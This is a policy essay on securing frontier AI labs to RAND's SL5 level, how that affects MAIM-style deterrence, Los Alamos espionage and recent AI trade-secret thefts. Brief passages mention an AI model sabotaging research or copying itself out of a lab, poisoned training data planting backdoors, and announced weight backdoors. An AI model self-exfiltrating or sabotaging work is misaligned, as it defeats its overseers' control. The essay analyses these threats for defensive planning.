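Thiergart and colleagues want to keep the models available to their owner as well as secret, yet their draft does not include blast protection either. It does not require armed guards, and it mentions fences only as one possible outer layer. This version covers only part of the eventual standard, so later ones could add guards. They are less likely to add blast protection, because the task force chose to start with whatever takes longest to prepare, including construction, and a bunker would take longer than almost anything else on the list. If its members had thought that SL5 required a bunker, they would probably have put it in the first version.

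Thiergart argued in 2025 that security would matter even if China caught up with the United States, because each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other. A lab that lost even days or weeks when AI began to automate research might never recover, so she thought it was too dangerous for the country to be that vulnerable. MAIM depends on labs having this vulnerability. The draft's measures against sabotage are data screening, signed code and staff vetting, which would not protect a lab from a missile strike.

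In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for air-gapped data centers with physical security to match the most secure military bases, including fortifications and an on-site response team. He wanted all researchers to work in rooms built for classified material, and he doubted that labs could reach this standard without the government. His subject was espionage, so he probably meant fortifications against intruders, but a foreign government could easily read the word as a plan for bunkers. RAND's SL5 also includes an air gap, vetting and classified-style rooms, but not fortifications.

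The military could still end up guarding an SL5 site. RAND expects that a lab would need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, companies would help run them, and the Department of Defense would handle physical security. Nevo does not say they should be able to survive an air attack. Even so, a rival would find it harder to see such a site as a private company's precaution against thieves, since its owner would be the same government that might use the model in war.

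### Where the labs stand in late 2026

Outsiders have to estimate how secure the labs are. In May 2025, Thiergart noted that there was no public statement of their security levels, and guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and others were well behind. Her guess is better than most because she knows the labs' security teams through the task force, but it is now a year and a half old.

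The labs' published commitments from that period were no more ambitious. Nevo found that Google DeepMind, in version 2.0 of its safety framework, planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 would not stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee. The second version of OpenAI's framework had no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blames competition, because a lab that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind them. A foreign power might also plant a backdoor for use in wartime, which would cost the company nothing until then.

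In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is long enough to tighten access and monitoring, but not to build shielded rooms or redesign chips.

The task force has a longer schedule. It wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. If both timelines are right, SL5 could arrive a year or more after the models that most need protecting.

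A lab could protect a finished model sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models, so they would not protect a model during training. The design splits the system into separate compartments, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proof that critical components behave as intended. RAND now says such a facility could be built with proven technology, two years after it called SL5 impossible. But the design is much narrower in scope than a working lab, with fixed software and few connections, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

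Nevo had already suggested starting with a small site of this kind, which could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training. IAPS's *After Mythos* likewise calls for a small pilot to find out what the strongest measures cost and whether they work. It also recommends that the National Security Agency help frontier developers detect threats, on a voluntary basis.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and in July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of groundwork for them. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identify where that guidance falls short. They cover only the computing environment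 and leave the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project. If that project specifies which walls and guards a lab needs against thieves, a rival government will be able to compare new construction with those specifications.

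## Whether isolation and guards stop state spies

SL5 rests on the premise that a lab can keep secrets from a hostile state by closing off the site, guarding it and vetting everyone who works there. The United States tried this during the Second World War at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. At least four people who worked there spied for the Soviet Union.

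### Security at Los Alamos

In late 1942, the US Army took over a boys' school on a remote mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and began building a town around it. One fence enclosed the town, another the technical area, and military police checked passes at the gates. Censors read the mail, which went through a post office box in Santa Fe. Residents could not tell their relatives where they were or what they were working on. Army agents investigated the staff and followed some of the senior scientists when they traveled.

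General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. He largely got this at the project's factories, where most workers had no idea what they were making. At Los Alamos, however, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, convinced him that scientists would solve problems faster if they could discuss the whole bomb. Scientists with white badges could do so freely and heard about each other's progress at a weekly colloquium.

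### What the four spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, had been spying for the Soviet Union for about three years when he arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944. The British had cleared him for secret work, and the Americans accepted their assurance. He worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In February 1945, while visiting his sister in Massachusetts, he gave a summary of the design to Harry Gold, a chemist and courier for Soviet intelligence. In June he drove to Santa Fe and gave Gold a fuller description, which he had written at Los Alamos with the files at hand and which included a sketch with the main dimensions. They met again in September. American codebreakers working on wartime Soviet telegrams found evidence pointing to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950.

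Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard physicist when he joined the laboratory. On leave in New York in October 1944, he found a Soviet contact and handed over a report on Los Alamos and its scientists. He later passed information about implosion through couriers, including his college friend Saville Sax. Hall and Sax reportedly set meeting dates in letters that referred to lines of Walt Whitman's poetry, which a censor would have had no reason to stop. The codebreakers identified Hall as well, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors could not use the telegrams in court without revealing that the Americans had read them, so he went free. The public learned about him only in the 1990s.

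David Greenglass, an Army machinist, worked on molds for the bomb's explosive charges. While on leave in New York in January 1945, he gave sketches to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. That June he gave more to Gold in Albuquerque for $500, the day after Gold had met Fuchs in Santa Fe. Soviet intelligence made a mistake by sending one courier to both men, because Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass. The FBI arrested Greenglass in June 1950.

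Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits, escaped notice the longest. He left the United States in 1951 and settled in Moscow. The FBI learned about his spying a few years later from an informant among American communists but kept it quiet. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes made it public in 2019. Nobody has established exactly what he passed on or how it left the site.

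All four had passes, and at least three of them delivered their information when they went on leave, visited family or drove to a nearby town. Searching cars and pockets more thoroughly might not have stopped Fuchs, who could have written out much of the design from memory. Stricter compartments would probably have protected more, since Greenglass saw only part of the work and had much less to give away than Fuchs. But even at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where Groves did get strict compartments, the Soviet agent George Koval had a radiation-safety job that took him from building to building.

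The Soviet Union tested a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949, before the Americans or the British had exposed any of these spies. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and a US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that the saving was at least 18 months. These estimates are uncertain because a bomb design is useless without plutonium, and the Soviet Union was short of the uranium needed to make it. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design laboratory, recalled that uranium seized in Germany had by itself saved about a year. If the supply of materials determined when the Soviet Union could test a bomb, the stolen design may have mattered less than the estimates suggest.

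The secrets were also hard to trust. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, thought the Americans might have planted false information, and Soviet scientists checked what they received. Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, so their separate reports on implosion helped confirm each other.

### Where isolation held

The same fences worked against Germany and Japan. Historians know of no source that either country had at Los Alamos, although both were at war with the United States and had much to gain from one. Unlike Germany and Japan, the Soviet Union already had sympathizers among the people the laboratory wanted to hire.

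The Soviet Union's bomb laboratory seems to have kept its secrets better. In 1946 the government chose the town of Sarov, about 400 kilometers east of Moscow, removed it from maps and later gave it the code name Arzamas-16. Troops guarded the perimeter, and in the early years staff could rarely leave, even on vacation. Nobody has publicly identified a Western spy who got a weapon design out. A CIA report in September 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which had taken place several weeks earlier. By then American aircraft were already collecting radioactive debris from the explosion, which the closed city could not hide.

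It is hard to know how much the fences contributed to this success. Soviet citizens could seldom travel abroad or speak to foreigners, and a secret police force watched them wherever they lived. A company in California could build similar fences, but it would be operating in a country without those controls. The United States also had less reason to steal a bomb design, since it already had one. The lack of known spies is weak evidence that there were none, since the public didn't hear about Seborer for more than 70 years.

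### Weights are harder to carry out than ideas

No one can memorize a terabyte of model weights the way a physicist could memorize the essentials of the atomic bomb. If a lab caps how fast data can leave, a disloyal employee who can only ask the model questions has no practical way to steal the weights. The danger comes from people who can copy the weights or tamper with the cap, and a lab can keep that group small.

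Los Alamos had a few thousand employees, so four spies is very roughly one in a thousand. If an AI lab had the same rate and 3,000 people could reach a secret, the chance that at least one of them was a spy would be about 95 percent. If only 50 could reach it, the chance would be about 5 percent. The real risk is higher because a spy service would concentrate on recruiting those 50, but the lab can also watch 50 people far more closely than 3,000.

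Research ideas are much more like the secrets of Los Alamos. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting them, and the experts consistently ranked human spying as the top threat. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. The experts thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many people need such an idea to do their jobs, and they still know it after they resign.

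RAND's earlier study listed 38 ways to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal ideas, and the additions include reading over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and approaching former staff. They also warn that a lab's own AI tools can spread information the lab meant to keep within one team. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's method to an engineer on another.

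The level meant to stop standard operations by leading spy services would require staff to report personal relationships, submit their publications for review and work remotely only from approved locations. The lab would also plant false details so that it could trace a leak to its source. The top level looks a lot like Los Alamos, with cleared staff, travel restrictions, living quarters on site and no remote work on the protected ideas. It is stricter in one respect, because nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That rule would forbid Oppenheimer's colloquium, which he wanted because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

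A thief may gain less from an AI idea than the Soviet Union gained from the bomb design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, much as the bomb design required plutonium. Some ideas also give an advantage for only weeks before competitors discover them independently, while others last for years and improve every model the thief trains afterward.

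### Thefts from AI companies

The best-documented recent case involved no break-in either. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding was starting a company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

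In their 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Ding copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Guards and badge readers are of little use against employees who help one another get around them. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that Judge Vince Chhabria had overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, although the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble,"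 according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

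The case is poor evidence about state spies, since the court did not find that Ding was one. It is better evidence of how little skill he needed to take ideas from one of the world's richest technology companies. A trained agent would presumably not have left the files in a Google account for months. Court cases in general are better evidence about clumsy thieves than skilled ones, because skilled thieves are less likely to be caught.

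In another case, prosecutors charged three engineers in February 2026 with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to unauthorized locations, including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The secrets concerned phone processors rather than AI. Two of the defendants allegedly used an even simpler technique, photographing hundreds of computer screens by hand, about 24 of them on the night before a trip to Iran, according to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Google*.

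If each screen showed 3,000 characters, those 24 photographs would hold about 12,000 words, enough to explain a new training method in detail. Photographing weights would be hopeless, because even a useful tenth of a 2-terabyte model would take more than 60 million photographs.

Hackers can steal ideas as well as model weights. According to 2024 press reports, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* relays the warning that a state such as China could just as easily have done it. An air gap around the weights would not have protected those conversations unless staff had held them inside it.

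### The argument that superpower-proof security is implausible

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that labs should not try to keep secrets from the most capable states. They expect that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus, and that a country would become less competitive in AI in the meantime. They say that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens, and that many of their colleagues would have trouble passing government vetting. If the companies dismissed both groups, many of these researchers would take their skills abroad. The companies would then have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site.

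They conclude that such measures would be "ineffective, self-destructive" and would make escalation under MAIM more likely. They would instead defend against well-funded terrorists and against insiders who want to release models for ideological reasons. They consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a superpower, because anyone who might want to build a biological weapon could get a public model. As a cheaper deterrent, they suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors. The announcement need not be true, as long as a thief worries about it as Beria worried about the bomb documents.

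Los Alamos supports part of this argument. The Army relocated the workforce in wartime, with powers that no AI company has, and spies still stole the design. But the history counts against the idea that a secure lab must remove its foreigners. Only one of the four spies, Fuchs, was foreign-born. A ban on foreigners would have missed the other three and excluded many of the laboratory's leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. All four spies had communist sympathies, and better checks for those would have caught more of them while excluding fewer good scientists.

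Nationality may matter more today for a different reason. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher who visits home, where officials press them to reveal research secrets before letting them leave. That could happen even to someone with no sympathy for the government. Travel rules address this risk more directly than dismissal does, though researchers who can't visit their parents may well resign.

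The objection about talent is much stronger for ideas than for weights. A lab can fill 50 sensitive posts with people who pass strict vetting and keep everyone else on staff, but it can't hide its research methods from the researchers who develop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas only at the second. A rival state could then learn how to train a similar model, but it would still need the chips and the time to do so.

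### The reply from those building SL5, and the skeptics

The people designing SL5 agree that many of these drawbacks are real. As the previous section described, Thiergart made similar objections to government clearances, strict compartments and a move to the desert, and the draft standard she co-wrote tries to avoid all three. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about what to do while the threat is still growing.

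In his proposal for a national security sprint, published by the think tank IFP, Nevo concedes that even if US security depended on AI systems tomorrow, the country would still be years away from protecting them. He therefore wants the government to start now on developing the chips, software, vetting procedures and buildings that SL5 needs, and decide later whether to use them. He argues that creating this option does not in itself slow AI development. The law could also change to allow closer checks on staff, as it has for nuclear power plants.

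This is a good answer to the objection that SL5 would take years, but a weaker one to the objection about people. Buildings and chips can be kept ready until a lab needs them. But researchers who joined an ordinary company would have to accept intrusive vetting, travel limits and windowless rooms within the six months the task force allows for the switch, and some would leave. The scientists at Los Alamos accepted similar conditions because of the war, which they expected to end.

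Some security practitioners, more pessimistic than Hendrycks and colleagues, doubt that any measures could reliably protect a file in daily use for two years against a state that had made stealing it a top priority. They also doubt that a lab would ever adopt the isolation and supply-chain rules that RAND describes. In their experience, organizations ask for the highest level of assurance, refuse to do what it requires, and settle for something much weaker that they call equivalent. The SL5 draft could be weakened in this way because it lets a company certify its own rooms.

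Outside testing would make it harder to pass off weak security as strong. Under the IFP proposal, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's login to imitate a spy on the staff. If the defenses failed repeatedly, that would support skeptics who doubt that isolation and guards can stop state spies. If the defenses held, the evidence would be more ambiguous, because American testers can imitate a foreign service's methods but can't spend years cultivating a sympathizer like Fuchs.

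## Which protections stop thieves but leave a strike possible

A lab's attempt to keep out state spies may fail, but it will still change what a rival can see and do. MAIM works only if a rival can watch a project and disable it, preferably without a missile strike. The table compares twelve protections by their effect on theft, on a rival's view of the project, and on three ways of disabling it. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are inferred from how the protection works, and the rest come from the SL5 draft, RAND, and published work on MAIM and the Gulf strikes.

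| Measure | Theft | Rival's view of the project | Covert sabotage | Open cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | Slow a copy from minutes to months or years | Little effect, since reports are small† | No effect† | No effect† | No effect† |
| Encryption in use | Hides weights from a hacked server | Little effect† | Reveals altered data | Little effect† | No effect† |
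| Staff vetting | Screens out some thieves | Fewer informants† | Screens out some saboteurs | Little effect† | No effect† |
| Emission shielding | Stops signals that leak keys | Stops eavesdropping† | Little effect† | No effect† | No effect† |
| Fences and guards | Stop burglars | Keep out visitors, but not satellites† | Hinder tampering in person† | No effect† | No effect |
| Air gap | Stops theft over the internet | Ends remote spying† | Stops remote tampering, but not poisoned data | Protects the chips, perhaps not power and cooling† | No effect† |
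| Supply-chain checks | Find some planted devices | Find some listening devices† | Find some doctored parts | Close some back doors† | No effect† |
| Counter-drone defense | No effect† | Little effect† | Stops some anonymous drone attacks† | No effect† | Stops some drones, but not ballistic missiles† |
| Blast-resistant walls | Little effect† | Little effect† | Limit damage from a planted bomb† | No effect† | Limit damage† |
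| Air defense | No effect† | Little effect† | No effect† | No effect† | Stops some missiles |
| Burial | Little effect† | Hides the layout† | Little effect† | No effect† | Protects the chips, but not all power and cooling† |
| Dispersal | Adds sites and links to guard† | Hides which site matters most† | Limits damage from one breach† | Makes it harder to reach every chip | Forces the attacker to hit many sites |

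The seven measures from bandwidth limits to supply-chain checks protect against theft but would not stop a missile. The five from counter-drone defense to dispersal make a strike harder but do almost nothing to prevent theft. Dispersal probably makes theft easier, because the lab has more buildings and links to guard. A lab can therefore secure its weights as thoroughly as it likes without making its campus harder to strike.

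Governments could agree to allow every measure against theft but ban or limit measures against missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises the idea of an international ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A similar ban on bunkers would reduce AI labs' protection against thieves very little.

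After the attacks on Amazon's sites, any site owner in the Gulf has good reason to want counter-drone defenses, which would also help against terrorists with cheap drones. But jammers and short-range interceptors would not stop a ballistic missile from a major power, so an agreement could allow them and still leave the site open to strikes by the states that MAIM is about. The agreement would have to specify which interceptors count as short-range, since some systems can shoot down both drones and cruise missiles.

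Security limits a rival's ability to monitor the project much more than its ability to strike it. Five of the seven anti-theft measures also hinder spying. Satellites would still show the campus, but the rival would need a source inside to find out whether AI systems had started designing their successors, and good security is meant to prevent it from having one.

### The route that thieves and saboteurs share

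Bandwidth limits and emission shielding restrict what leaves a lab, so they obstruct a thief, who has to get something large out, but barely affect a saboteur, who only has to get something small in. In principle, a lab could rely mainly on these protections. A rival's hackers could then corrupt a training run but couldn't steal the model, which is close to what MAIM's supporters want.

In practice, the lab could not leave a way in open to Chinese saboteurs for long. Staff carry weights between sites on encrypted drives, and an intruder with enough access to ruin a model might also be able to divert a drive or steal its key. Competitors, extortionists and the lab's own AI could use the same opening. Thiergart and colleagues include among the threats an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out, and they say the defenses against it overlap substantially with those against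 hostile states.

The draft's hardware rules show how hard it would be to separate protection against theft from protection against sabotage. Chips in an enclave must prove their identities to each other before they exchange data, and each must be able to prove to a distant computer which firmware it is running. Labs test a sample of chips on delivery to check that they reject unsigned code, and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other defense. That person could then copy the weights or ruin them, and an X-ray that finds the alteration prevents both.

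Tamper detection, a protection against theft, might even help a saboteur. The draft says that chips may erase the sensitive data they hold when they detect tampering. That would keep the data from a thief who opened the case, but an attacker who could trigger the erasure across a whole data hall would interrupt the training run. The lab would probably lose only the work since its last save.

Security specialists have little interest in leaving labs open to sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. The participants' top ten priorities included a national strategy to deter states from both theft and sabotage, encryption in use, and tamper-proof hardware modules for storing weights. Under the strategy, the United States would commit to responses such as sanctions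 if a state stole weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to labs, so they have a commercial interest in more security, but they disclose this and the participants chose the ranking.

A government could threaten different responses to theft and sabotage, even though a firewall can't distinguish between them. It could promise severe punishment for stealing weights and a milder response to disrupting a project that broke an agreed limit. But it would often have to choose a response before it knew what the intruder wanted. Gekker and colleagues recommend keeping the public version of the strategy less specific than the classified one, which would allow the government to make this distinction without announcing it.

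### If only missiles are left

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect well-funded projects, perhaps with state backing, to become much harder to sabotage as AI systems find and fix software flaws and help monitor the site. If cyberattack and sabotage both stopped working, MAIM would depend "solely on threatening ballistic attacks", which they consider dangerously unstable. In their example, a government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government fires missiles at the building and risks a nuclear war.

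Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that security wouldn't have to be perfect to cause this problem. A state with weak hackers might lose its covert options while stronger states kept theirs. Even a state whose hackers could still get in might be unable to do enough damage. They don't conclude that governments should give up on deterrence, because a race to build AI also risks nuclear war and they can't determine which risk is greater.

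Power and cooling are the most obvious exception to their assumption that a rival who can't hack a secured lab has no option short of a missile strike. The SL5 draft applies its strictest building rules to areas with a network path to protected information. The cooling plant and transformers can be outside those areas, as long as they have no such path and their pipes and cables leave no gaps in the shielded walls. A lab could therefore follow the draft and still run its chillers from an ordinary networked controller. Hackers who took over that controller couldn't steal any weights, but they might be able to stop the training run.

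Past attacks on electricity supplies suggest how much time this would cost a project:

- In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours.
- In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands that reconnected it to the grid out of step.
- In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. Repairs took 27 days, although the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. Investigators never publicly identified the attackers.

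So a rival could halt a campus for hours or weeks without a missile, perhaps anonymously. But IAPS counts sabotage as meaningful only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. One attack on a substation would probably fall well short of that, unless it destroyed large transformers that the owner had no spares for. The owner could also guard the substation, add generators and isolate the controls. Thiergart and colleagues list availability among their goals, so later versions of the standard may well require some of these measures.

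IAPS lists other hostile acts that fall between cyberattacks and missiles. A state could secretly hire local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, damage grid connections or blow up a data center. It could also assassinate leading researchers. Securing the weights does little to prevent most of these acts, so a state would still have options besides missiles. But some of those options could provoke a war almost as easily as a missile strike.

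Poisoned training data could still get past an air gap. IAPS suggests that China might plant hidden backdoors in American models this way, or claim to have done so. An army that couldn't rule out a backdoor might hesitate to let the model control its weapons. This wouldn't slow training, but it could reduce the military advantage that China feared. A false claim would be easy to make, though a lab with good records of its data and code would have more reason to dismiss it.

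A rival could also cut off the lab's supply of chips, which no guard or air gap at the lab would prevent. But the United States and its allies dominate the production of advanced chips, so China could make less use of this option against an American lab than they could against a Chinese one.

Covert sabotage may always have been a weak threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would usually only delay a project. Developers track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware also tends to leave much of its target intact. Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the ones it could have reached.

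If each act of sabotage set a lab back two weeks before its staff noticed and recovered, a six-month delay would take 13 successful attacks, and the lab would learn something about the attacker's methods from each one. Barnett and Scher worry that states could run out of methods as they use them and labs improve their defenses. In the policy exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress more slowly. MIRI cautions that the sample is small and that people playing a game may be more willing to continue than a real government.

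If MIRI is right, better security removes less of MAIM's deterrent than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, because hackers could never have stopped a determined project. Security would still take away an easy way to send a warning, so the rival's first unmistakable warning might be a damaged substation or a missile strike.

A reader who replied to the IAPS essay guessed that there was a 95 percent chance that China would use the milder forms of sabotage but only about a 20 percent chance that it would attack directly. Suppose sabotage delays a project by one month and a direct attack delays it by six. The expected delays are then similar, at 0.95 months and 1.2 months. But if direct attack were the only option, the project's owner would have an 80 percent chance of no delay, and everyone would face a 20 percent chance of an attack that could start a war. The delays are invented and the probabilities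 are one person's guess, but the example shows how taking away milder options can make deterrence more dangerous without making it much stronger.

The same reader expected that if cyber defenses became too good, China would give up rather than escalate, and would focus on speeding up its own AI project. Deterrence would then fail quietly, and the race would continue.

### A level between terrorists and states

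Some of MAIM's supporters and analysts would limit how secure labs become, so that rivals aren't left with only missiles. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2025 post presenting the strategy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, repeats the paper's advice to defend against terrorists rather than superpowers. IAPS more bluntly advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue SL5. Rivals could then see more of a project and use cyberattacks more effectively, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles. IAPS's author presents this advice as the logical consequence of that preference and doesn't endorse it.

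According to Barnett and Scher, such a policy would need security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough to let states watch and sabotage each other's projects. They pose this as a research question and doubt that the resulting standoff would be stable.

SL3, which RAND designed to stop a criminal gang of ten people with $1 million, may be too weak against well-funded terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $30 million on its chemical weapons by some estimates. SL4 would be safer, and a state could still break in by making the lab a top priority. But SL4 is also meant to defeat the standard operations of leading spy services, which a rival would use to monitor the lab from year to year. The rival might therefore lose track of the project long before deciding it was dangerous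 enough to justify a top-priority operation.

AI could also narrow the gap between gangs and states. If "several months" means six months and "years" means two years, RAND's SL3 attacker (a gang) has 60 person-months of labor, its SL4 attacker (a standard state operation) has 1,200, and its SL5 attacker (a top-priority state operation) has 24,000. A gang would match a standard state operation's labor if AI tools made each member 20 times as productive, but would need a 400-fold gain to match a top-priority one. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI helps attackers find weaknesses and launch attacks on a larger scale.

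But besides labor, a spy service has agents inside companies, access to shipping routes and equipment, and decades of practice, none of which a gang can get from a chatbot. The gap between them should therefore close faster in software than in human spying or tampering with hardware. A middle level that depended on unrepaired software flaws would be the first to fail.

AI could also strengthen defenders, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows which side it will help more. If it favors attackers, gangs will get through defenses meant to stop them, but if it favors defenders, even states may be unable to get in. To stop gangs but not states, a lab would have to keep adjusting its security to a range whose limits it couldn't measure, and its staff would have to leave some weaknesses unrepaired on purpose. A security chief is unlikely to agree to that, and a court is unlikely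 to accept it as a defense after a theft.

A middle level of protection would also let states steal the weights, and each state that did so would have its own copy to protect from terrorists. If each holder had an independent 5 percent chance each year of losing its copy to a non-state group, the chance that at least one of four holders would lose its copy in a given year would be about 19 percent.

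Governments have a mixed record of keeping dangerous secrets. In the 1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, one of the world's most capable spy services. A month later, North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. These secrets spread even though Pakistan and the United States had good reason to guard them. A state that stole an AI model might likewise fail to keep it from terrorists, even though it would have good reason to, since they might use the model against that state too.

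The idea is more workable if a lab leaves its site open to damage rather than its weights open to theft. Terrorists who shoot out a transformer may delay the lab by a month, but they don't get a model that can help them build a biological weapon. A lab could therefore aim for SL5 around the weights and accept that a state could cut the power. IAPS's advice to build data centers far from cities and military bases fits this approach, because a strike would kill fewer people and a remote campus is probably easier to guard. The lab would still have more outages than necessary, and the rival still couldn't see what was happening inside.

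### Agreed inspection and joint off-switches

States could agree to inspections that replace some of the information spies lose when labs improve their security. Barnett and Scher point to the Open Skies treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory to observe military activity. They also suggest tracking the locations of all AI chips, which would make a secret data center less likely. Inspectors would enter by agreement, so a lab could escort them and control what they took out. How much they should see is a separate problem, because a visit can also help a spy or someone choosing targets.

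Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections and other verification to eventually supplement espionage and sabotage. They think that states will accept these measures only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage can create that pressure. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without the inspections it is demanding. The state might instead have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI work, and its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

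Today a rival can probably learn a good deal by spying on poorly protected labs, which gives it some basis for making demands. If the labs reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029 before governments agree on inspections, the rival will lose that source and have nothing to replace it. A government that wanted both strong security and a calm rival would therefore start negotiating inspections before the SL5 facilities opened.

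Inspection provides information but doesn't stop a project. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. They rate the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt and high under a standoff based on sabotage. These ratings are their own judgments, and they already favor a halt, but an agreed way to stop a project has an obvious advantage over bombing it.

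The American and Chinese governments could share an off-switch if the chips at a frontier campus ran only with a license that both had to renew every week. Either government could then stop the project within a week by refusing to renew it. That should be fast enough if fully automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence. The refusing government wouldn't need a spy inside the lab, and it would never hold a copy of the weights.

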